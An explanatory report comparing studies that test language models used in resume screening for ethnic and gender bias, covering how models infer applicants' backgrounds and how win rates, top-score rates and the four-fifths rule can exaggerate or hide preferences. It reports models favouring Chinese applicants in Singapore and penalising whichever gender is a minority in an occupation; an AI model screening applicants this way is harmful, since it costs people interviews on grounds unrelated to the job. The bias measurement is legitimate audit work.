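Chen and Xiao ran the missing test on their own resumes, where the language line never changes. They used nine fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Each model read one resume at a time, with no job description, and chose one of the five backgrounds or "Cannot determine". It also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 and could quote up to two phrases as evidence. Running every resume three times on every model produced 16,740 answers, but the repeats add little independent evidence because Chen and Xiao set the models to give their most likely answer each time.

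The reported recovery rate is the share of resumes for which the model named the intended group. Macro-F1 is a different measure, so the Sydney and Singapore figures can't be compared directly. A model picking one of the five groups at random would have a recovery rate of 0.20.

The overall recovery rate was 0.757, averaged over what Chen and Xiao call the "held-out" models, presumably ones not used to develop the markers. At the explicit level, where a resume might mention an association named for the group, every model recovered the background every time. If the three levels count equally in the overall rate, the community and subtle levels average about 0.64.

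Languages are enough to reveal an applicant's ethnicity, and so are clubs and community work when their link to an ethnic group is obvious enough. If an employer deleted the language field from resumes like these, most applicants' ethnicity would still be recognisable.

With subtle markers, the best model recovered 69.0% of the intended backgrounds and the worst only 8.6%. An auditor who used only explicit markers would have found no difference among the nine models. Chen and Xiao argue persuasively that audits should therefore report how strong their markers are.

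A rate of 0.086 is less than half of what random guessing would give. Chen and Xiao found that even with subtle cues, the models tended to choose a group rather than answer "Cannot determine", so some of the low scores probably come from wrong guesses. A low recovery rate is not a form of privacy, because a model that mistakes a Vietnamese applicant for a Chinese one and is biased against Chinese applicants would still penalize the Vietnamese applicant.

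The Sydney study has no equivalent test for gender, but this hardly matters because languages added almost nothing to the gender scores in Singapore.

### How hard the researchers pushed for an answer

The request was worded differently for the two cities. Tan and colleagues told the model it was a "demography classifier" with expertise in Singapore and listed the kinds of marker to look for. They asked for two or three sentences about the markers, followed by a "probabilistic best guess based on stereotypes", and told it to answer "Unsure" only if the resume had no markers.

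They also supplied an example in which an applicant who knows Italian and Spanish and plays rugby is identified as a Caucasian man. Every Caucasian applicant in the set lists two European languages besides English, so the example reveals part of the answer. Even with this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro-F1 of just 0.882 when it saw only the languages. It labelled between 98 and 100 percent of the Chinese, Malay and Tamil resumes correctly, so nearly all of its errors must have been on the Caucasian resumes. This may be because people of any ethnicity can study a language like Italian.

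Chen and Xiao did not encourage the model to guess and allowed it to decline. No model declined at the explicit level, which makes that result more convincing. The wording of the request seems to matter little when the markers are obvious, but it could matter a great deal when they are faint, because a model told to guess from stereotypes will turn a slight hint into an answer. The Singapore scores probably show the most that those models can infer when told to guess.

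The same difference makes it hard to compare models with people. The annotators were free to choose "Cannot determine" and did so in more than a fifth of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to guess. Its gender score of 0.980 may reflect the instructions as much as any greater skill at reading the markers.

### Clues outside the personal section

An employer could cut the whole section on languages and interests. Without it, the Singapore models did no better than chance at identifying ethnicity and gender, but Gemini had invented the work history that remained. Real careers vary more, so they may still give a model clues.

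For *Invisible Signals*, a master's thesis at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, Buyreu Real (2025) trained language models on more than 900 real resumes to predict applicants' gender, perceived origin, religion and sexual orientation. For each trait, Buyreu Real ran twelve experiments that kept or removed different groups of words, such as occupations, places and skills. The models predicted gender and perceived origin reliably. Words about occupations were the main clue to gender, and place names indicated origin almost directly. The models failed to predict religion and sexual orientation, possibly because the resumes held few clues or the groups were too uneven in size.

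Some of the gender clues were job titles like "waitress", which a simple rule could change. Places are harder to remove, because a screener needs to know where someone has worked, and deleting every university and city from a resume would delete much of the applicant's experience.

Word choice may also offer clues, even when two resumes describe the same career. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, point to research suggesting that employers infer gender from such clues when names are missing. Two studies from late 2026 look for the same kind of clue in resumes written by language models. Such resumes are a growing share of what screeners read, since many applicants now have a chatbot draft or polish theirs.

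In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) started with 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company. They paired each profile with 40 names, divided equally between German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women, and had several models write a German resume for each of the 1,200 combinations. The facts in each profile stayed the same across all 40 names. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*.

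Next they trained a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts, to guess the gender of the deleted name from the remaining words. They tested it on resumes from profiles it had not seen in training, where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model that wrote the resumes | Gender guessed correctly | Ethnicity guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
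| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The best clue that a person was a woman was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. The classifier relied on it in all thirty repetitions for each of the three models. German also has *Fachmann* for a male specialist and *Fachfrau* for a female one. The neutralising rule turned both into *Fach-mann/-frau*, which hid the gender but still showed that the original word was gendered. ChatGPT tended to use a gendered word for men and *Fachkraft* for women. For Gemini, the corresponding clue for men was *Profi*, short for "professional".

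Only a few words revealed gender, and on ChatGPT's resumes the classifier needed about five on average. Leininger and colleagues also compared the texts with established lists of assertive and caring words, which earlier researchers have associated with men and women, and found no consistent difference across the models. Replacing all three German words with *Fachkraft* would remove the strongest clue, although *Profi* would still identify some men in Gemini's resumes.

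The classifier found almost no trace of ethnicity. ChatGPT sometimes listed Turkish as the mother tongue of applicants with Turkish names, but not often enough to help the classifier. In Singapore and Sydney, the researchers had supplied the ethnic clues as facts about the applicants' lives. When the facts were the same for everyone, the models' wording added no clues that this classifier could use.

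The other study, *Automating inequality?*, by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, appeared online in the journal *PNAS* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 resumes in English for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random in the prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender in 81 percent of cases. English has far fewer gendered nouns than German, so German grammar can't be the only reason resumes reveal gender.

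Neither study shows that people reveal their gender in the same way when they write their own resumes. In both, the model was given the applicant's gender or name before it wrote anything. Applicants can avoid this, and Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the request and adding it afterwards.

The German classifier learned from hundreds of labelled resumes that *Fachkraft* went with women's names. A language model that screens applicants has no such labels and may not associate the word with women. In the Singapore and Sydney tests, the language models themselves made the guesses, so those tests are stronger evidence than the German result about what a screening model can infer.

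### From a guess to a decision

In all of these tests, the task was to identify the applicant's background, whereas a screening model's task is to judge how well the applicant fits the job. The model may be able to identify the applicant's group without using it in that judgment. The professionals in Singapore recognised the ethnicity on nearly every resume, but this alone doesn't show that they would base hiring decisions on it.

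Leininger and colleagues call leakage a prerequisite for later bias and warn against treating it as evidence of discrimination. They are right that it is a prerequisite if leakage means any difference in the text as a whole, because a screener could treat men and women differently only by chance if their resumes did not differ. But a screener can disadvantage a group without identifying it. Amazon's program took marks off for women's colleges, and it could do that without inferring that the applicant was a woman. A model that fails the guessing test could likewise mark down a hobby listed mostly by women.

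Wording can also affect hiring in ways other than revealing an applicant's gender. Qu and colleagues cite a study in which women who used less feminine language in their cover letters were less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields. If employers had only used the wording to guess gender and preferred men, they should have favoured those women. Instead, the employers seem to have had expectations about how a woman should write.

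The Bocconi study measured both leakage and screening. Bot Mutiny reports that the average gap between men's and women's screening scores was nearly zero, but this average combines two opposite effects. In comments collected by SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains that the models penalised applicants of whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. The differences were small, around 2.7 percent of the score in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than one worker in ten is a woman, a female applicant's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

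Even these gaps don't show that the gender cues left in a resume after the name is removed affect a model's decision. The researchers signalled gender to the models with an explicit statement or a name, and the results depended partly on which they used. A model that reacts to the word "female" may not react to phrasing that a classifier with 81 percent accuracy has learned to associate with women.

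The Sydney study comes closest to testing the connection, because Chen and Xiao had the same models identify applicants' backgrounds and score them for a job, using the same resumes. The models identified the intended background every time when the markers were explicit, but any difference in scores common to the minority groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

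## How is a preference between equal candidates measured, and can the measurement create one?

The Singapore and Sydney studies may disagree partly because the two teams calculated bias from the models' answers in different ways. Some of these measures can show a large effect when a model has almost no preference, or no effect when it has a strong one.

### Win rates

In one of the two Singapore tests, the model reads a marked resume alongside the neutral resume for the same job, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The marked resume earns one point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss. A group's win rate is its average number of points:

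> win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) ÷ comparisons

Suppose the resumes written for Malay women win 45 comparisons out of 100, tie 30 and lose 25. Counting each tie as half a win, their win rate is 0.60. A model unaffected by the extra lines should give every group a win rate of 0.5.

Each group has 500 marked resumes, so its win rate for one model is calculated from 500 pairs. Tan and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders, because a language model comparing two texts may favour the first or second one regardless of content.

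Swapping the order of the resumes stops a habit of picking the first one from looking like a preference for a group. A model that always picks the first resume will pick the marked resume in one order and the neutral one in the other, so the marked resume earns one point and then none. The average is 0.5, which is the ideal result, even though the model's choices don't depend on the content of the resumes.

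Three invented models with the same win rate show how much the average can conceal.

| Invented model | Average points, marked resume first | Average points, neutral resume first | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declares a tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the first resume | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prefers the marked resume for half the jobs and the neutral one for the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

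An employer could use only the model in the top row with confidence. The model that always picks the first resume would fill posts by upload order. The model in the bottom row might score an engineer's resume higher for listing a robotics club and a preschool teacher's lower, and the average would show neither effect, as in the Bocconi study.

Swapping the order of the resumes can also hide most of a real preference. Suppose a model picks whichever resume comes first in 80 percent of pairs, and picks the marked resume in both orders in the other 20 percent. The marked resume wins half the time in the first group and every time in the second, so its win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. If position had no effect, the win rate would have been 1. An auditor can detect the problem by counting how often the same resume wins in both orders, which here is one pair in five.

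### One point out of a hundred

In the other Singapore test, the model sees one resume at a time and scores it from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues then suppose the employer shortlists only the resumes with the highest score for that job, including ties. The comparison covers all 41 versions, including the neutral one.

> top-score rate = jobs in which a resume from the group reaches the highest score ÷ all jobs

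An indifferent model would give all 41 resumes the same score, so the ideal is 100 percent for every group.

Suppose a model gives 80 to every resume for every job, except that Malay women always get 79. The top-score rate is then 0 percent for Malay women and 100 percent for everyone else. A penalty of thirty points would produce the same figures, because the top-score rate doesn't measure how far a group fell below the top score. The actual differences in Singapore were closer to one point than to thirty. When the models gave scores without explanations, no group's average was more than about 2.3 percent from the model's overall average, or roughly a point and a half on a typical score of 68.

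Tan and colleagues warn correctly that rankings based on scores can turn small differences into a yes or a no, which is a good reason to test for them. But their test uses 41 nearly identical applicants, which makes the contest as close as possible. Among 90 real applicants spread evenly over thirty different scores, an applicant who loses one point drops about three places. That could decide the outcome for someone at the edge of the shortlist, but it would make no difference to most of the others.

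The top-score rate also depends on how finely a model grades. A model that scores only in multiples of five may give all 41 resumes an 80 despite a slight preference, and so achieve the ideal rate. If a model uses every whole number, the same preference will show up as repeated missed shortlists.

Each group also has five chances per job, because it enters five resumes and needs only one of them to get the top score, while a real applicant sends only one. Suppose four of the Malay women's resumes score 70, and the fifth, which mentions designer cakes, scores 80, as do all the other groups' resumes. The group's top-score rate is then 100 percent, although four of the five women missed the shortlist.

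Random variation is another problem. Tan and colleagues scored each resume once, at the setting where a model gives its most likely answer. In their stability check on the neutral resumes, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 69.44 in all ten runs. The average for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini drifted from 68.02 to 67.48 as the repeats accumulated, so some of its scores must have changed between runs.

Half a point is a small error in an average, but much smaller errors can upset a contest for the top score. Suppose all 41 resumes for a job deserve 70, and each has a one in twenty chance of getting 71 instead. A group reaches the top if one of its five resumes gets the lucky point, or if nobody does:

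> chance that none of the 41 scores 71 = 0.95⁴¹ ≈ 0.12
>
> chance that at least one of the group's five scores 71 = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23
>
> top-score rate ≈ 0.12 + 0.23 = 0.35

This model has no preferences whatever, yet it keeps each group off the shortlist for about two-thirds of the jobs.

### Disparity and deviation from the ideal

Tan and colleagues summarise each model with two numbers. Both start from the eight group rates, which can be win rates or top-score rates.

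> disparity = highest group rate − lowest group rate
>
> deviation from the ideal = distance from the average group rate to the ideal, scaled to run from 0 to 1

For top-score rates, the deviation is 1 minus the average. For win rates, it is the distance from 0.5, divided by 0.5. The win-rate formula must include this division because GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, has an average deviation of 0.818 over the two tests. Without the division, the win-rate deviation could not exceed 0.5, so the average could not exceed 0.75.

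The numbers measure different things, as two more invented models show.

| Invented model | Win rate of four groups | Win rate of the other four | Disparity | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model A favours any resume with a section on languages and interests, and treats all eight groups alike. Model B favours four of the groups over the other four, but these opposite preferences cancel out in the average. An employer who chose the model with the smaller average deviation would therefore pick B, even though B discriminates between groups and A does not.

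Deviation mostly measures the effect of having the extra section at all, since only the neutral resume lacks it. This effect can be large. Sydney's marker-free section won 64.8 percent of forced choices, which would be a deviation of about 0.30 on the Singapore scale, compared with an average of 0.201 for the eighteen Singapore models in the paired test.

In the scoring test, the models' average deviation was 0.702, and Tan and colleagues conclude that scoring "departs far more from its ideal". But the scoring ideal is harder to reach. A model meets the ideal for pairs if wins and losses balance, while the ideal for scores requires 41 scores to be exactly equal, all 100 times. The model above that gave extra points at random had a deviation of 0.65. Disparity, which does compare groups, was almost the same in both tests, at 0.065 for pairs and 0.063 for scores.

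Individual models rank very differently on disparity and deviation. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the largest disparity of the eighteen models, 0.122, but the fifth smallest deviation. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B tied for the smallest disparity, 0.035, but its deviation was larger than Gemma's. Tan and colleagues advise employers to look for a model that is low on both. Disparity seems to be the measure that matters for an employer worried about discrimination.

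Disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest of eight estimates, so random error makes it come out above zero even for a model that treats all groups alike. If each estimate has a typical random error of two percentage points, and the errors are independent, the gap for such a model will average nearly six points. A disparity of 0.06 from one model is therefore weak evidence of bias. The evidence is stronger if the same groups finish at the top and bottom in model after model, as they largely did in Singapore, although all eighteen models read the same forty sets of lines.

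### What happened with GPT-5 mini

GPT-5 mini has the largest deviation of all. Its top-score rate, averaged over the eight groups, was 6.5 percent. Taken with the definition above, this figure has an odd consequence:

> 8 groups × 6.5% = 52%

Resumes marked with a group's languages, clubs or hobbies reached the top score in at most 52 percent of jobs, a figure that assumes no two groups ever tied for it. In the remaining jobs, at least 48 percent, the neutral resume must have had the top score alone. On this calculation, GPT-5 mini often gave its best score to the applicant who listed no languages, clubs or hobbies, so an employer using it would be penalising people for listing them, whatever their ethnicity.

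The 48 percent figure depends on how the top-score rate is defined. Tan and colleagues describe it as the proportion of jobs in which a group achieves the maximum score, which suggests that each group counts at most once per job. If their code instead counts each of a group's five resumes separately, a rate of 6.5 percent means that an average of 2.6 of the 40 marked resumes get the top score in each job, and the neutral resume may never have won alone.

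The paired test gives some reason to doubt the second way of counting. Each group's win rate is based on 1,000 answers scored in half-points, so it changes in steps of 0.0005. Tan and colleagues publish each win rate as a percentage above or below the model's average, and for GPT-5 mini those percentages change in steps of about 0.06. That fits an average win rate of about 0.84, so the model strongly preferred resumes with the extra section when comparing pairs. It could still have given those resumes lower scores when rating them one at a time, but that would be a remarkable reversal. The released code should show which count is right.

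### The four-fifths rule

Employment auditors in the United States usually compare groups by a ratio instead of a difference. The OECD's *JobFair*, a catalogue entry on a method for testing hiring models for gender bias, gives the formula, which it calls the impact ratio:

> selection-rate ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

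The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for this ratio. Each group's rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's, according to *Evaluating AI fairness and accuracy in hiring models* by Eightfold, which sells hiring software and applied the rule to its own product. The women in the example fall below the threshold, as do the applicants with Black-sounding names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Those applicants had a callback rate of 6.45 percent, against 9.65 percent for applicants with white-sounding names, which gives a ratio of 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign but does not settle whether an employer broke the law, since the employer can try to show that the selection method is related to the job.

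The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the American government may soon withdraw in part. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared at the time of its report. The Commission says its withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn.

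The ratio of two selection rates can suggest a large disparity when the difference between them is small, or a small one when the difference is large. Rates of 2 percent and 1 percent are one point apart, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 98 percent and 80 percent are eighteen points apart, but their ratio is 0.82, which passes, even though applicants in the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

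The ratio test is even stricter when a model has to choose one of two resumes. The rule was written for employers who can shortlist both applicants, but in a forced choice, a small preference raises one applicant's selection rate and lowers the other's by the same amount. If a model picks the Anglo resume 56 times out of 100 and the Vietnamese one 44 times, the ratio is 0.79, which falls below the 0.8 minimum even though the model is only six points from an even split.

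### Sydney's forced choices

Chen and Xiao used this kind of test to see how much the design of a paired comparison affects its result. They collected 41,717 comparisons from the same nine models as in the guessing test, using three instructions about ties.

When the instruction forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio against an Anglo comparator was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. In a head-to-head comparison, that ratio means the Anglo resume is chosen about 72 times out of 100 and the other resume about 28. An auditor who tested only this instruction would have had a striking disparity to report.

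When the instruction allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons. A tie was the right answer, since the applicants did not differ in anything relevant to the job.

A simplified example shows how the same model can produce both results. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply. Suppose it gives 96 percent to a tie, 2.2 percent to the Anglo resume and 1.8 percent to the Vietnamese one. Its most likely answer is then a tie. If ties are forbidden, the other two probabilities effectively become 55 and 45 percent, and a model set to give its most likely answer will pick the Anglo resume every time. If the lean is similar in other pairs, forbidding ties will make a slight preference look absolute, even though it would not show up with ties allowed.

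When a model must choose between equal candidates, something other than ethnicity can decide the choice. Chen and Xiao found that under forced choice, the order of the two resumes strongly affected which one won. Order can produce a false gap between groups if one group is in the favoured position more often. A model that always picks the first resume would give a ratio of 0.39 if the Anglo resume came first in 72 percent of pairs. If each resume comes first equally often, the same model gives a ratio of 1.

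They also found strong content effects. The passages for different backgrounds have to describe different activities, and one may sound more impressive or read better. Using two texts for each background and level only slightly reduces the influence of any one sentence. When a judge must find a difference between two otherwise identical resumes, it can compare only those passages, so a slightly better verb could decide the choice. The ratio of 0.39 may partly reflect a preference for Anglo applicants, but it doesn't show how much, so Chen and Xiao are right to call it an apparent ratio.

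Forced choice is still worth testing. A recruiter with one interview slot left must choose, and software that ranks applicants may require the model to pick a winner in every pair. If a company uses a model this way, a test that forbids ties is the realistic one, and a slight lean towards Anglo applicants would lose other applicants interviews, even if the model would have called a tie when allowed to.

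Allowing ties can also make a preference look smaller than it is. Suppose a model ties 94 percent of the time and splits the other 6 percent 72 to 28 in favor of the Anglo resumes, the same proportion as in the forced choice. If a tie counts as half a point, the Anglo resumes have a win rate of about 0.513 and the others about 0.487. The ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The same underlying preference could therefore give a ratio of 0.39 or 0.95, depending on whether a sentence in the instructions allows ties.

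Neither number measures how strong the preference is compared with differences in qualifications. Bertrand and Mullainathan could estimate that a white name had about the same effect as eight more years of experience, because experience varied across their resumes. A paired test of models could make a similar estimate by adding months of experience to the Vietnamese applicant's resume until the model picked it as often as the Anglo applicant's. If one month were enough, the preference would rarely decide between real applicants, who differ by far more than that. If it took five years, the preference could affect many real decisions, even if the model often called identical resumes a tie.

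Scoring is a rougher version of the same measure, and Chen and Xiao found only very small differences when they used it. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a similar contrast in separate experiments, where no disparity was apparent when the models evaluated each resume on its own.

### How much of this applies to Singapore?

The Singapore paired test avoids the two faults that matter most in the Sydney study. Tan and colleagues let the models declare a tie, so no model had to choose a winner. They also showed each pair in both orders, so a tendency to pick the first resume could not favour a group.

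Nor did their models retreat into ties as most of the Sydney models did. The published deviations put a ceiling on how often they can have tied. If a model ties in 80 percent of its comparisons, the marked resumes get 0.4 from those ties, and their win rate has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 however the other comparisons turn out. That is a deviation of at most 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. More generally:

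> share of ties ≤ 1 − deviation from the ideal

The average deviation in the paired test was 0.201, so the models tied in at most about 80 percent of comparisons on average. Most of the Sydney models tied at least 94 percent of the time.

The Singapore models compared a resume that had a section on languages and interests with one that had none. That is a visible difference and a fair reason to prefer one of them, so the result doesn't mean that ethnicity affected their choices more. In the Sydney comparisons with an Anglo resume, both applicants had the section. Sydney's nine models are also all fairly small, while Singapore's eighteen range from Qwen3-8B to large commercial systems such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

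The objection about content applies almost fully to the Singapore study. A tie option lets a model avoid picking a winner when it detects no difference between two resumes. But if it favors one resume because of a difference in content, such as Malay versus Mandarin or ordinary member versus club president, that preference still affects the group's win rate and therefore the measured disparity. Swapping the order of the resumes doesn't remove this effect.

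Another problem is that Tan and colleagues never compare a Chinese applicant directly with a Malay one. They compare each with the neutral resume and measure the disparity as the difference between the two win rates. This can understate a preference if the model strongly favors any resume with the extra section. Chinese and Malay applicants might both beat the neutral resume 95 percent of the time, for a disparity of zero, even if the model would choose the Chinese applicant in every direct comparison. GPT-5 mini's average win rate is near 0.84, which leaves less room at the top for a difference to appear than an average near 0.5 would.

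Comparing every group with a neutral resume may have been a way to limit the number of comparisons. Eight groups make 28 pairings, and with five resumes per group there are 700 direct pairs per job. Testing them all in both orders over 100 jobs would take 140,000 comparisons for each model, against 8,000 with the neutral resume as the common opponent. A sample of the direct pairs would have required far fewer than 140,000, and the models would have faced a choice that employers actually face, between two people who both filled in the section.

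The problems with order and ties don't affect the Singapore scoring test, in which the model reads one resume at a time. Its weak point is the top-score rule, but Tan and colleagues also publish the average scores. Comparing those averages with Sydney's is far fairer than comparing a top-score rate with a forced-choice ratio.

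## Which groups did the models favour?

In the Singapore tests, resumes with Chinese markers did best and those with Indian or Malay markers did worst. The preference was consistent but small. The highest and lowest group averages differed by about one point out of 100. In the Sydney tests, Chen and Xiao found no background that the models consistently marked up or down.

### Ethnicity in Singapore

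Tan and colleagues ranked the eight groups from 1 (best) to 8 (worst) for each of their eighteen models and averaged the ranks. A group the models neither favoured nor disfavoured would average about 4.5. In the paired test, Chinese men averaged 1.32, and the two Indian groups came last at about 6.6. In the scoring test, Chinese men came first again, but with a weaker average of 2.25, and Malay women came last at 6.64.

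Chinese men's average position of 1.32 seems to combine two runs of each of the 18 models, one that asked for reasons and one that didn't, because 18 whole or half positions can't produce that average. If so, Chinese men came first or tied for first in at least 25 of the 36 runs.

Unlike average positions, the win rates show how large the margins were. The next table gives them for the paired test in which the models weren't asked for reasons, averaged over men and women and over all eighteen models.

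| Occupations | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly women | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Balanced | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

Every figure is above 0.5, probably in large part because of the bonus for having the extra section, so the differences within each row matter more than the absolute values. Chinese resumes have the highest figure in all three kinds of occupation. Their lead over the lowest group is about seven percentage points in balanced occupations and about half that in the others.

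For the scoring test, Tan and colleagues report the percentage by which each group's average score is above or below each model's overall average. The next table shows those percentages averaged over the eighteen models and converted to points, assuming a typical score of 68.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.56 | +0.49 |
| Caucasian | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Malay | −0.11 | −0.37 |
| Indian | −0.18 | −0.48 |

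Chinese men score about one point higher than Indian women, who have the lowest average score. But Malay women reach the top score least often, so which group ranks last depends on the measure.

### What such gaps would do to a shortlist

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors who have faced a common opponent, can estimate how a Chinese applicant would do directly against an Indian one. It turns each win rate into odds and compares them. For balanced occupations:

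> Chinese odds = 0.648 ÷ 0.352 = 1.84
>
> Indian odds = 0.580 ÷ 0.420 = 1.38
>
> chance that the Chinese resume wins = 1.84 ÷ (1.84 + 1.38) = 0.57

The Chinese applicant would win about 57 of 100 such contests, counting a tie as half a win. A screener with no preference would give each applicant 50. The true figure could differ, because a model may behave differently when both resumes have the extra section.

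The effect of a difference in scores depends on how much real applicants differ from each other. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 real CVs several times each. Their figures imply that the CVs' scores had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of roughly 12 to 17 points.

Suppose an employer shortlists the top tenth of a large pool, the scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and one group's average is a point below another's. Of every 1,000 applicants from each group, the employer would shortlist about 107 from the favoured group and 93 from the other, a ratio of 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the scores were much closer together, with a standard deviation of five points, it would shortlist about 119 and 84, a ratio of 0.70, which fails.

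A one-point gap would leave most decisions unchanged in an ordinary pool, but it would lower an applicant's chance of an interview by about 13 percent on each application, which matters to someone who sends fifty.

Random variation between runs can be larger than this difference between groups. GPT-6 Luna's scores for an unchanged CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. This variation can hurt an individual applicant, but it affects all groups alike and averages out over many applicants, whereas a preference for one group does not.

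### How far the models agree

The average disparity was between 0.063 and 0.072 in both tests, with and without a request for reasons. The order of the groups is better evidence of a preference, because it was similar across models.

Tan and colleagues checked this with a Friedman test, which ranks the eight groups within each model, averages each group's ranks over all the models, and measures how far those averages are from 4.5. If each model ordered the groups at random, a group's high and low ranks would mostly cancel out, leaving its average near 4.5. Differences as large as those in Singapore would then have a probability of less than one in 100 million, in either test and with either prompt.

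A related number, Kendall's W, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. Without a request for reasons, it was 0.73 in the paired test and 0.48 in the scoring test, and the lowest value in any condition was 0.42. A simple formula converts W into the average correlation between the orders that two models give:

> average correlation = (18 × W − 1) ÷ 17

This gives an agreement of about 0.71 for pairs and 0.45 for scores, so the score results can differ between models. For example, the group with the lowest top-score rate was Caucasian women with GPT-5 mini and Caucasian men with Qwen3-8B.

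The result is less certain for Malay women in general than the tiny probability suggests, because every model received the same five sets of lines for them. The models' results are also not independent, since some models come from the same developer and their training text overlaps.

Agreement among models also matters to applicants. Someone whom one employer's model ranks low can usually apply elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers' models have the same preferences. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied this in *Monocultural Biases* with ten open-weight models from different developers. Each model repeatedly chose between two American candidates whose names and graduation dates signalled race, gender and age. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

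By this measure, the ten models excluded 17.3 percent of candidates. If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, the figure would have been about 1.1 percent. Much of the agreement arose because the models rated the same candidates as better qualified, which is not a fault. But the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because the models disfavoured applicants over 40. Bone and colleagues contrast this with research on large American employers, whose discrimination against Black applicants varied widely from firm to firm.

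### Men and women in Singapore

In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 positions. Men's leads in the table of average scores were small, ranging from 0.07 points among Chinese applicants to 0.30 among Indian applicants. With a typical gap of 0.2 points, the shortlist in the example above would include about three more men than women for every 1,000 applicants of each gender.

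The paired test gives a different result from the scoring test. Men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian applicants, but below them among Indian and Malay applicants. Indian men came last, slightly behind Indian women. Tan and colleagues conclude that the resumes of Malay and Indian women had the worst outcomes, but this is true only of the scoring test.

The rankings also seem to depend on the occupation. Fifteen of the eighteen models ranked Chinese men first in balanced occupations, and twelve did so in male-dominated ones. Only four did in female-dominated occupations, such as nursing and preschool teaching. Chinese resumes still had the highest win rate in those occupations, so Chinese women probably ranked first in many of the other fourteen models. This resembles the Bocconi result, in which models penalised whichever gender was the minority in an occupation.

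American audits of recent models have mostly found a preference for women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on about 6,000 real job postings, using pairs of applicants who differed only in name. Each model had to decide whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, had an invitation rate 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 2.12 points higher for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Of the twelve later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. All thirteen later models either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap by race.

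Using American resumes, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also found small preferences for women and for Black applicants in several models. The models usually did not mention gender or race when explaining their decisions.

Even the same model can favour different genders in the two settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 percentage points in the American test by Gao and colleagues. In Singapore, its average scores were higher for men in all four ethnic groups, by nearly 2 percent among Malay applicants. The American pairs had different names and identical careers, while the Singaporean men and women also had different clubs and hobbies. The Singapore result is therefore poor evidence that current models prefer men in general.

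### Differences between models

The eighteen models' disparities, averaged over both tests and both prompts, ranged from 0.031 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The next table groups the models by developer.

| Developer | Models | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 0.031 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.041 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 0.035 to 0.078 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.063 to 0.072 |
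| xAI | 1 | 0.095 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.091 to 0.109 |
| Google | 5 | 0.037 to 0.120 |

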